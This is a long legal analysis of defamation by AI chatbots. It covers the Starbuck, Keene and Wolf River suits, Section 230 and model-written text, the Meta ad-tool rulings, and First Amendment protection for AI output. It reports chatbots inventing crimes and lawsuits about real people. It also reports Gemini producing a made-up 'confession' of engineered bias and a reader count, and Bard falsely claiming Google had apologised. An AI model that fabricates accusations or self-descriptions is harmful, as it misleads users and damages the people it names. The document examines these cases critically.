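Starbuck's evidence of deliberate bias comes largely from Gemini's own answers. He alleges that the chatbot, when questioned, "admitted" to an engineered bias meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. The figure of 2,843,917 readers also comes from Gemini's answers, as does a statement that Google would probably be legally responsible.

None of this is good evidence. An employee's confession carries weight because the employee was there and may know what happened. A model generates sentences about its own design the same way it generates sentences about a stranger, by predicting text that fits the conversation. Unless the company connects it to the relevant records, it has no access to information about its engineers' motives or to other users' chats. If a user presses it about bias, a confession becomes a likely continuation. The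 reader count is a seven-digit number preceded by "approximately", which does not suggest that the model looked it up in a log.

Starbuck's own complaint gives the best reason to distrust chatbots' admissions. According to Starbuck, Bard falsely reported that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him. Gemma, another Google chatbot, retracted a sexual abuse accusation as fabricated, then in the same answer attributed different accusations to the women it had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the supposed admissions "red herrings" and considers the alleged notices far more important.

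Google similarly argued that Starbuck could not ask the court to believe that Google's AI constantly misstates the truth and then to trust it on this one matter. Adams replied that accepting this argument would mean inferring that the AI never told the truth, and she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. That reply is a little unfair, because a source can be right about many things and still have no access to the facts in question. But whether Google's chatbot had access to usage logs or design records is a question of fact, and the court had no evidence on it. "Sensational as that theory may be," Adams wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

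Her caution follows from the Delaware standard, but if other courts are equally cautious, anyone who can get a chatbot to generate a confession may be able to force its maker into an expensive search of company records. Discovery should at least make the confession unnecessary, since engineers can testify about how they trained the model and server logs can show how many people asked about Starbuck.

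Another of Starbuck's allegations is somewhat better evidence of bias. He says Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused to produce arguments for executing the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This comparison tests the system's behaviour instead of relying on its description of itself. But it is a single pair of prompts, and Bard can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even a consistent difference would not show that anyone intended it.

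### Notice in Keene's case

In Keene's suit in the federal court in Chicago, the notice Google received matches the falsehood more closely. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Durkin's ruling of 14 September, which records Keene's allegation that Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025. An apology matters because it removes the company's usual excuse that it could not tell an honest complaint from a false one. Durkin let the claim continue over three overviews that described Keene as serving a life sentence. Keene reports a repeat in June 2026 that named the same prison town as one of those three. His amended complaint alleges that Google failed for seventeen months to take reasonable corrective steps, and Bot Mutiny reports that he presents this as proof of malice.

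To use the notices, he needs readers who saw a false overview after Google had learned of the error and had a reasonable time to act. This is difficult because the two overviews that family and friends saw appeared between 24 and 30 May, and he first complained on 27 May. Much could therefore depend on when his named witnesses saw the results.

Durkin also refused to follow *Walters* on how a reader would understand the words. He reasoned that someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts, whereas Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had many signs that it was inventing things. He also reasoned that a link to an accurate Wikipedia page did not make up for a false summary, because readers with no reason for suspicion would not click on it.

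### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, whose legal name is LTL LED, is Minnesota's largest solar contractor, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Google's search box also suggested the settlement when someone typed the company's name. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued the company.

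Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview described a suit over misleading savings claims, high-pressure selling and hidden fees, and that none of the web pages the Overview cited contained any of this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the allegation that one customer raised the claims with Wolf River on 5 March 2025 and then ended a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had explained that they were false. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* mentions Reddit posts that cited Google's results, including one that called Wolf River a "possible devil corp."

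The company says Google's errors cost it $24.7 million in 2024, and it has estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. A court will want to know how many of its lost sales the company would have lost anyway, for example to rivals or because of interest rates. But if even a few customers testify that they left because of the overview, their testimony would prove publication, belief and loss.

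If Wolf River is a private figure, it needs to prove only negligence, and the facts suggest a precaution that a jury could easily understand. Before showing a summary that accuses a business of fraud, Google could have had software check that the cited pages contain the accusation. Wolf River says its executives tried Google's correction tools without success. Landymore's *Pants on Fire* reports that Google says it acted quickly to fix the problem once it learned of it. The jury may have to decide which account is right, and whether fixing one summary after a complaint is enough when similar mistakes about other businesses are foreseeable.

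The fault standard is less certain than press reports imply. Volokh thinks Wolf River appears not to be a public figure. But *MyPillow Lands Hard in Judge Wright's Court* explains that Minnesota can treat corporations as public figures under its own law, a question the US Supreme Court has not decided. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's highest court required a company suing a media defendant to prove actual malice when the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. Google could argue that an attorney general's suit against the state's largest solar contractor meets that test. Wolf River could answer that a search engine writing its own summaries is not a media defendant, and that the public had no legitimate interest in a suit that did not exist. The second answer is weaker because courts usually judge public interest by a statement's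 subject, not its truth.

The standard also affects what Wolf River can recover. Minnesota ordinarily presumes damages for libel, but Steenson (2020) notes in *Public Officials, Figures, and Controversies in Minnesota Defamation Law* that the rules change when a private claimant is involved in a public controversy. In a letter to Google, Wolf River claimed presumed damages on top of its lost sales. If the subject is a matter of public concern and Wolf River can prove only negligence, it cannot recover presumed damages, and its case will depend mainly on the cancelled contracts.

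That letter also affected which court would hear the case. A defendant from another state can move a suit worth more than $75,000 to federal court, but only within thirty days of learning that the case qualifies. Google received the letter, with its figure of $24.7 million, on 14 March 2025 and did not move the case until 9 June. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that this was too late and sent the case back to state court, where large companies are often thought to do less well. His ruling, the latest reported step in the case, did not address whether Google was at fault.

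### Which claimants can win?

Under the negligence rule, a business like Wolf River has the most workable case because it can name customers, produce contracts and pay experts to explain what Google should have done. A private person such as Dr. Vale has nearly the same legal claim but much less reason to bring it. She can recover for distress and damage to her reputation as well as for a cancelled appointment, but expert evidence about how a careful developer tests its models could easily cost more than she would win. She may also never learn what the chatbot has told other patients.

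Public figures are unlikely to win a case over a first falsehood unless internal documents show that somebody intended it or had serious doubts about output of that kind. Their chances improve if they send the company a specific notice with proof, then find a reader who received the same falsehood after the company had time to act. Keene may be able to do this. Starbuck's position is less certain because the outputs about him kept changing, so he needs a court to accept that people at Google who knew of earlier fabrications were reckless about new ones.

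Much will depend on who inside the company has to receive the notice. If only notice to the engineers counts, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to a department that has no control over the model. Adams refused to rule out the legal department, so that strategy is risky in Delaware, at least until a court has seen evidence of who at Google can stop an answer.

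## Does Section 230 protect a company from suits over text its own model wrote?

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. If it does, most of the disputes over meaning, publication and fault become irrelevant, and a judge would have to dismiss a suit like Wolf River's however false the statement was and however often Wolf River had complained to Google. The closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In two of those cases, judges refused at an early stage to apply Section 230 to text that Meta's software had allegedly written.

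### Whose information is it?

Congress passed Section 230 to overturn a libel ruling. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory message because Prodigy had deleted other messages for bad taste. CompuServe, which had no opportunity to review material before it went online, had escaped liability in a similar case. Moderating message boards therefore increased a company's risk of liability.

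Subsection (c)(1) removes that penalty. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. A defendant who wants the protection must satisfy three conditions:

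1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that covers practically every website and app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. Somebody else provided the information, and the defendant did not help to create or develop it.

A chatbot company easily meets the first two conditions, since many people use its servers and a libel claim treats the defendant as a publisher. The dispute is about who provided the information. A company that qualifies stays protected regardless of what it knows, even after it receives a complaint, unlike a service under the EU's hosting exemption.

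### Material contribution and neutral tools

In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski gave the most influential account of what it means to develop information. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before users could search or post, the site made them state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and choose from menus the kinds of people they would live with. It used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two fair housing groups sued.

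The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site for its questions, because the site had written them. The court also denied protection for the menu answers and the filtered search, because the site had forced users to supply the allegedly illegal information. But it held that Section 230 did protect the site for an "Additional Comments" box in which users could write what they liked. Some used it to rule out tenants by race or religion, but the site had not asked them to.

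Under Kozinski's test, a website develops unlawful content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message is still protected, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses protection because the deletion makes the message libellous.

Offering "neutral tools" does not count as development. Kozinski's example is someone using an ordinary search engine to look for a "white roommate". He explained an earlier case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com*, in the same way. A prankster had used a dating site's forms to create a fake profile of an actress, and nothing about the forms had encouraged the libel. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, complains that the *Roommates.com* opinion used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it,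 and that no tool is really neutral.

Kozinski also told courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites would not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". An AI company would quote that line, but he was writing about claims that a website had encouraged somebody else's illegal content. His tests interpret the word "development", and the statute separately denies protection to anyone who *creates* the information. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court that finds the AI company created the output need not ask whether the company's tools were neutral.

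### The arguments over AI output

The simplest argument against immunity is that the company's software wrote the text. If a user asks whether Dr. Vale is a good dentist and the model writes that she was convicted of fraud, the user did not write that claim, and perhaps nobody else did either.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think it does not protect a company from suits over text its own model wrote. Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that when someone challenges content ChatGPT has created, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026). Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Wyden, a Democratic senator, agrees. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute 27 years after they wrote it, and neither man could have had language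 models in mind in 1996. Still, their agreement makes it awkward for a company to argue that Congress intended immunity.

People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch as well, but his remark was more tentative than they tend to suggest. During oral argument on 21 February 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, he said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that such output is not protected. He then added, "Let's assume that's right", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. He was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

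Eugene Volokh objects that immunity for libel a chatbot invents would, in words that Brown quotes, "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". When a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim cannot sue Facebook but can sue the user. If a chatbot invents the libel in answer to an innocent question, there is no such user to sue.

The argument for immunity begins with the list Gorsuch was paraphrasing. Section 230 covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so Congress plainly expected protected services to process other people's text as well as carry it. A search summary is a digest in the ordinary sense of the word. But the list appears in a definition of who may claim the protection, and a company can qualify as an interactive computer service, as Roommates.com did, and still have created the content at issue.

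The law professor Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input", because the public wrote its training text and a user writes each prompt. Courts have protected search engines that choose and excerpt pages by algorithm. The Congressional Research Service says two federal trial courts also protected autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search, because the suggestions only reflected what other people had typed or published. A language model also predicts likely next words, and it produces lawful and unlawful answers by the same process, which makes it look like a neutral tool.

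This argument would excuse too much. The lawyer's article *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) repeats Volokh's reply that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. Autocomplete is also a poor comparison. If a search engine suggests "fraud" after a dentist's name, other people have probably connected the two, but a chatbot may produce the word because it often appears in text about dentists in the news. The argument that the user prompted the text would also have protected a newspaper that invented an answer to a reader's letter.

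Miers no longer holds the position. She told Brown that chatbots reflect their developers' editorial framing, and that the companies are therefore "at least partial 'creators'" of the output. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, because she thinks it unfair to hold a company liable when a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

The original purpose of Section 230 gives AI companies only a little help. Like Prodigy, which received more than 60,000 messages a day, OpenAI cannot have a person read everything its product sends out. But Congress was worried about a rule that punished services for moderating. Holding a developer liable for its model's libels doesn't punish it for filtering the output, because a developer that filters faces no more liability than one that doesn't, and should be sued less often.

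### The rulings on Meta's advertising tools

Andrew Forrest is an Australian billionaire whose name and face have appeared since 2019 in Facebook advertisements for fraudulent investments, mostly in cryptocurrency. He complained to Meta repeatedly, then sued in a California state court, which dismissed his case in 2022, mainly under Section 230. He amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court. On 17 June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts, of the Northern District of California, refused to dismiss the claims for negligence and for misuse of Forrest's name and likeness. Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) lists other claims that he dismissed, including one for failure to warn.

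Forrest alleged that scammers supplied raw material and that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like. He said it mixed images and text and used generative AI to produce versions that people were more likely to click on. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked. But Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so Meta had to establish it, and the company had not shown beyond dispute that its contributions were unrelated to what made the advertisements illegal. Goldman thinks Pitts should have demanded more detail. He compares the case with *Goddard v. Google*, in which Google had made suggestions to advertisers and still won under Section 230.

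*Bouck v. Meta*, in the same federal district, involved tools that wrote more of the text. The claimants saw Facebook and Instagram advertisements for investment groups, joined groups on WhatsApp, and bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a penny stock that soon became nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America. The claimants alleged that the scammers behind the advertisements had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to rewrite an advertiser's text and alter its images.

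On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his order, which relies on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns, and it produced several. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without a scammer's prompt, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

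The experiment is good evidence of what the tool can do, but it does not show that the tool wrote the fraudulent parts of the advertisements these claimants saw. Seeborg did not have to decide whether it did, because at this stage he took their allegations as true.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, another case about advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had helped the scammers reach more people. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had written the false endorsements, and that the allegation that Meta amplified them was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". Read together, his two rulings mean that Section 230 protects a company when it spreads someone else's falsehood, but not when it adds false words of its own.

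Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026 under a different federal statute, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many class actions that use state law to complain of false statements about securities. Meta had argued that if it helped to write the advertisements, then the suit was about Meta's own false statements and the 1998 act applied. Seeborg agreed. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that a colleague of Seeborg's followed him in two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on 17 July. These dismissals don't concern defamation, but nobody will now test the March ruling against evidence in *Bouck*.

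*Forrest* may still provide such a test. On 10 August 2026 the court found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to keep data on how its tools altered the advertisements. It held that any reasonable social media company would know such data was central to a Section 230 defence. Where the delivery records are missing, the court will presume that Meta's software applied every alteration it had created for that advertisement. According to Goldman's update, the court will also instruct jurors that if they find Meta meant to deprive Forrest of the evidence, they may infer that it was unfavourable to Meta.

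These are trial court rulings about advertising, and no other court has to follow them. But their reasoning seems to apply more strongly to chatbots. In *Bouck*, a criminal supplied the central lie and Meta's software allegedly improved on it. When a chatbot invents a conviction in reply to a neutral question, no one else supplied any part of the lie. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 never covers newly generated text, only text that the system copies word for word from a user or an indexed page. That rule would be simple to apply, but it is stricter than *Roommates.com*, which protects edits unrelated to the illegality.

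### Four ways to call a dentist a fraudster

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a model it developed, and the chatbot tells a user that Dr. Vale was convicted of insurance fraud. Whether Section 230 protects the company probably depends on where the accusation came from.

The company's case is strongest if the chatbot quoted a patient's online review word for word, with a link, because the patient provided the information and the software only chose it, as a search engine would. The main risk is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that Section 230 did not protect a feed that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A court that treats a recommendation as the platform's own act might treat the selection of a quotation the same way. But appeals courts in New York and California have held that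 Section 230 protects recommendations.

A faithful summary of the same review is a harder case. The words are new, but the patient supplied the accusation, and the model added nothing that makes it defamatory. Under the material contribution test in *Roommates.com*, this looks like an editor trimming for length, and the company should win. On Goldman's reading of *Bouck*, it would lose, because the sentence did not exist until the software wrote it. The material contribution test gives the more sensible answer, since Dr. Vale can still sue the patient and the summary does no more harm than a quotation would. But that answer depends on the summary being faithful. If the review said that Dr. Vale had been *accused* of fraud and the chatbot reports a conviction, the software has changed the meaning much as an editor would by deleting the "not".

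The chatbot may instead have joined true facts about Dr. Vale to true facts about a Dr. Vail who did go to prison. The closest precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found an entry that ran the words "indecency with a child" into the title of his unrelated lawsuit, with an ellipsis between them. A Texas legal digest had listed the two cases one after the other. O'Kroley sued Google and lost. Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for the Sixth Circuit that removing spaces and changing fonts were ordinary editorial acts. The ellipsis that created the false impression came from the digest's preview, not from Google.

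That last detail hurts AI companies, because Sutton would have needed another reason if Google had added the ellipsis. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing's software added the "however" that connected the educator to the terrorist, a word that appeared in neither man's biography. A company could reply that every fact in such a summary has a human source, but the claimant is complaining about the false statement that two people are one person, which only the software made.

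If the model invented the conviction, the company has almost no defence under Section 230, because no one else provided the information. Wolf River's case would fall into this category if, as it alleges, none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit. The company would have a reasonable defence if a user supplied the lie, for example by asking for a news story about Dr. Vale's fraud conviction, and the model merely repeated it. But if the model added a prison sentence and a tearful apology in court, *Bouck* suggests that Section 230 would not protect the company from claims over those additions.

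Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe AI products as lying on "something like a spectrum" between search engines and creative engines, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. This description is correct but incomplete, because a single answer can contain a quotation, a summary and an invention. Courts will therefore have to examine the sentence at issue as well as the product. Since the company has to establish the defence, it will need records of which pages the software retrieved and what they contained. If the model answers from its training alone, the company will rarely be able to identify anyone else as the source of the text.

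### Why the chatbot cases have not settled it

Companies sued over chatbots have mostly not raised Section 230 as a defence. OpenAI did not invoke it against Mark Walters, and Google's motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit did not rely on it. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, had not raised it in a case over harm to a user, according to an expert quoted in Fortune (2025). He took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work.

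That may be true, but there is also a tactical explanation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had little reason to risk an unfavourable precedent when it could win on ordinary defamation grounds, as it did. If a company loses on Section 230 in a weak claimant's case, later claimants with stronger cases can cite the ruling. A company may also want to argue that the output is its own constitutionally protected speech, which is hard to reconcile with arguing that someone else provided it.

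*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described generative AI features that evaluate, transform or summarise content as an "issue of first impression", meaning one without a precedent. It cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), in which a federal court in California held that a website keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts, but that case was about removing users' words, not writing new ones.

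An appeals court may take years to decide whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model wrote. On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), writing for the EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because small services will have to pay for lawsuits they should never have had to fight. Judge Kozinski had written in 2008 that the section protects websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. An AI company that raises the defence in California and loses will now normally have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. If a judge instead dismisses a claimant's whole case under Section 230, the claimant can appeal at once, so an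 early victory for a company may be the quickest way to a precedent.

### Can someone who reposts chatbot text claim immunity?

Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service as well as its provider, so it may protect someone who copies the chatbot's answer about Dr. Vale word for word onto a social network. The defence requires that the information came from another information content provider, which the statute defines as a "person or entity". A program is probably neither, but the company behind it is an entity. If that company is even partly responsible for creating the answer, the reposter has passed on information from another provider. A stronger argument that the AI company wrote the text therefore also strengthens the reposter's defence.

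When AEI defended the *Walters* ruling, it assumed that journalists remain liable for unchecked chatbot answers. They do in a printed newspaper, but Frederick Riehl edited a website. Had he pasted ChatGPT's accusation there verbatim, he could have argued that Section 230 protected him. If courts accept that argument and also let a general warning protect OpenAI, a person in Walters's position could have nobody to sue, even after thousands of people had read the accusation.

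Reposters can lose the protection in several ways. Anyone who asked the chatbot for the accusation arguably helped develop it, and users are always responsible for what they add. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes two Missouri cases from October 2025 about state senators who shared a post that wrongly identified a man as an illegal immigrant and the gunman at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade. One added "CLOSE THE BORDER" and the other a longer caption about violent illegal immigrants. The court held that neither had immunity for his own words, although Goldman doubts that the shorter caption was false by itself. In *Chabot v. Frazier*, a Texas appeals court declined to find immunity for a man who allegedly republished a news story under his own headline after learning of its errors.

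*Batzel v. Smith* (2003), which Kozinski discusses, raises another, less obvious obstacle to Section 230 protection. The Ninth Circuit held that an editor who circulated someone's email might not be protected if the sender had not offered it for publication online. A chatbot's answer goes to one person in a private conversation. Its maker surely knows that people often publish such answers, but knowing this is not quite the same as offering them for publication, and a claimant in Dr. Vale's position would argue that the difference matters.

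A deployer that licenses its model from someone else can make the reposter's argument too. The health-information company could say that the developer provided the sentence about Dr. Vale, and it would have little trouble with *Batzel*, because the developer supplies text for its customers to show the public. But the deployer requested the text and usually wrote the instructions that shaped it. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect a website that paid researchers for confidential telephone records and resold them, because the website was responsible for developing what it had solicited. The comparison is imperfect, since Accusearch paid for material that was unlawful to disclose, whereas the health company wanted accurate answers.

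### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection in civil claims and criminal charges involving the use or provision of generative AI. Axios' *First look* (2023) reports that it would also have let people sue in state or federal court over harm from AI models. Congress Docket's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act* (2023) shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

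Critics objected mainly to the bill's breadth. TechFreedom, a think tank that organised a coalition against it, objected that it covered any online service if the "underlying conduct involves the use or provision" of generative AI. On that wording, a social network might lose its protection for merely hosting a libel that a user had written with a chatbot. Brown prefers to let courts work through the cases, partly because small companies might withdraw useful products if they had no defence. A narrower bill could have withheld protection only from the company whose system generated the unlawful part of the text. *Roommates.com* and *Bouck* already support roughly that rule, so such a bill would have made the law more certain more than it changed it.

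In December 2025 a bipartisan group led by Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the section two years after enactment. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) contrasted the talk of reform and repeal in Congress with what the courts had already done to the law. Repeal would make little difference to a claimant like Wolf River, whose complaint is about text that apparently had no human source. It would matter far more to search engines that quote other people's pages and to users who pass on chatbot answers.

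## Does the First Amendment protect text that no person wrote?

Congress can repeal Section 230, but no statute can remove First Amendment protection, which comes from the US Constitution and bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Section 230 ends a suit, while the First Amendment lets a libel suit continue but makes the claimant prove fault under the rules in *Sullivan* and *Gertz*. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output probably has the same broad protection as human writing, with the same exceptions, including defamation.

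If the First Amendment covers chatbot text, Robby Starbuck must prove actual malice in any American court, and no state may impose strict liability for a chatbot's false statement on a matter of public concern. Most laws that restrict chatbot text because of its content would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it. If the First Amendment does not cover the text, a state could make developers strictly liable even for errors about public officials. State libel law generally requires fault anyway, so little would change at once, but legislatures and judges could change that law. Judges in the libel cases, including Tracie Cason in Georgia and Thomas Durkin in Chicago, seem to have applied the actual malice rule without first asking whether the output was anyone's speech.

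An AI model has no constitutional rights of its own. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) cites a federal appeals court's ruling that a talking cat "cannot be considered a 'person'" under the Bill of Rights. Any First Amendment protection for the model's output must come from the rights of the company that built it or of the people who use it to read or write.

### The company as speaker

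In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare a developer to a newspaper publisher. A publisher influences what the paper prints by hiring reporters and setting procedures, much as a developer influences what its model writes by choosing training text and adjusting the model with human feedback. They admit that this argument may go too far, since companies make many decisions that affect their speech but are not themselves speech. They also acknowledge that a developer's staff may never have seen or even imagined a particular output, and they call the company's own rights a hard question.

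Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the First Amendment does not protect text that no person wrote. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that it protects video games because they communicate ideas from their makers to their players. The maker of *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, had something to say about such states. The maker of a language model, by contrast, wants a product that can write about practically anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though presumably nobody at OpenAI is trying to communicate ideas about them.

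Volokh and colleagues point out that developers train models to favour some kinds of content and avoid others, and that small teams sometimes tune a model to reflect their own views. Salib replies that instilling values is not the same as speaking. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer, and may dislike her. The same applies to a corporate developer, in his account, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them speaks through the model, the corporation has no right to assert.

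Salib's article discusses the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* only as a pending case, and the 2024 decision weakens part of his argument. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own content rules to curate its main feed, even if it accepts most posts and has no single message. The Court relied on an earlier case about parade organisers who admitted nearly every group, where it had held that a speaker does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message".

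So a developer doesn't need an opinion about rootworms to make an expressive choice. Training a model never to write racial abuse is probably such a choice, and a state would struggle to forbid it. But the right to exclude some text does not make everything else the model writes the developer's speech. *Moody* concerned posts that people had written, whereas nobody wrote the sentence about Dr. Vale's fraud conviction and nobody at the company chose to include it.

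In a footnote, the Court also said it did not address algorithmic feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards. The footnote rules out reading *Moody* as broadly as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) does. That article, by two lawyers at White & Case, reads the decision as treating the difference between human and algorithmic judgments as irrelevant.

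Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote completed the majority for this part of the opinion, addressed the gap in a concurrence. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects it. She left open whether a human being has made an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what is hateful. She noted that technology may "attenuate the connection" between moderation and the human right to decide which ideas deserve expression. That connection is even weaker with a chatbot, because the model composes the words as well as judging them.

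A sensible approach would examine each of the developer's choices separately. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took roughly this position at a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that some but not all of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive. Under this approach, the First Amendment could protect a developer's rules about abuse without protecting a false sentence about a dentist.

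### The user as reader

Volokh and colleagues think the best case for protection rests on the rights of readers. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information even when the source may have no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it relied on the addressees' rights to strike down a law that made Americans ask for communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. A government that banned Aristotle's books would violate his readers' constitutional rights, even though he has none himself. Volokh and colleagues argue that if a state restricted AI output that criticised the government or discussed abortion, readers would lose arguments that might change their votes, whether or not a machine can mean anything by them. Barthold (2026) also warns, in *AI and the First Amendment*, that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers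 AI may give.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that speech requires intention, and that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it. The comparison is weak because a chatbot's case for a carbon tax may persuade its reader, while someone who hears a tree fall learns only that it fell.

Salib accepts that readers have some rights in AI output, but argues that these rights are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, requiring the government to give little more than a legitimate reason. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court protected a foreign union organiser who already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. Both were immigration cases, so Salib says immigration cannot explain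 the difference. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face.

These precedents give Salib's argument weaker support than it needs. As he notes, *Bridges* interpreted a statute instead of ruling directly on the Constitution. Courts defer to officials on visas and prison discipline for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. *Lamont* is a closer match because it concerned written material for willing readers inside the country. The Court said it based that decision on the addressee's right, though Salib distinguishes the case as one about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

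The reader's right is harder to apply to defamation, since nobody benefits from reading a false claim that Dr. Vale committed fraud. Salib concludes that laws against false output should easily survive First Amendment challenges. In his view, the government may discourage speech by a speaker without rights, even if some valuable speech is lost along with the false speech.

This is the weakest part of his argument. *Sullivan* protects some falsehoods because fear of liability would otherwise suppress true statements. A developer that was strictly liable for every error about a senator might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about senators' legal troubles. A voter who asked about a real conviction would then get no answer, and the voter has First Amendment rights. This seems to be the best argument for applying *Sullivan* to chatbots, and it works even if the developer had nothing to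 say about the senator.

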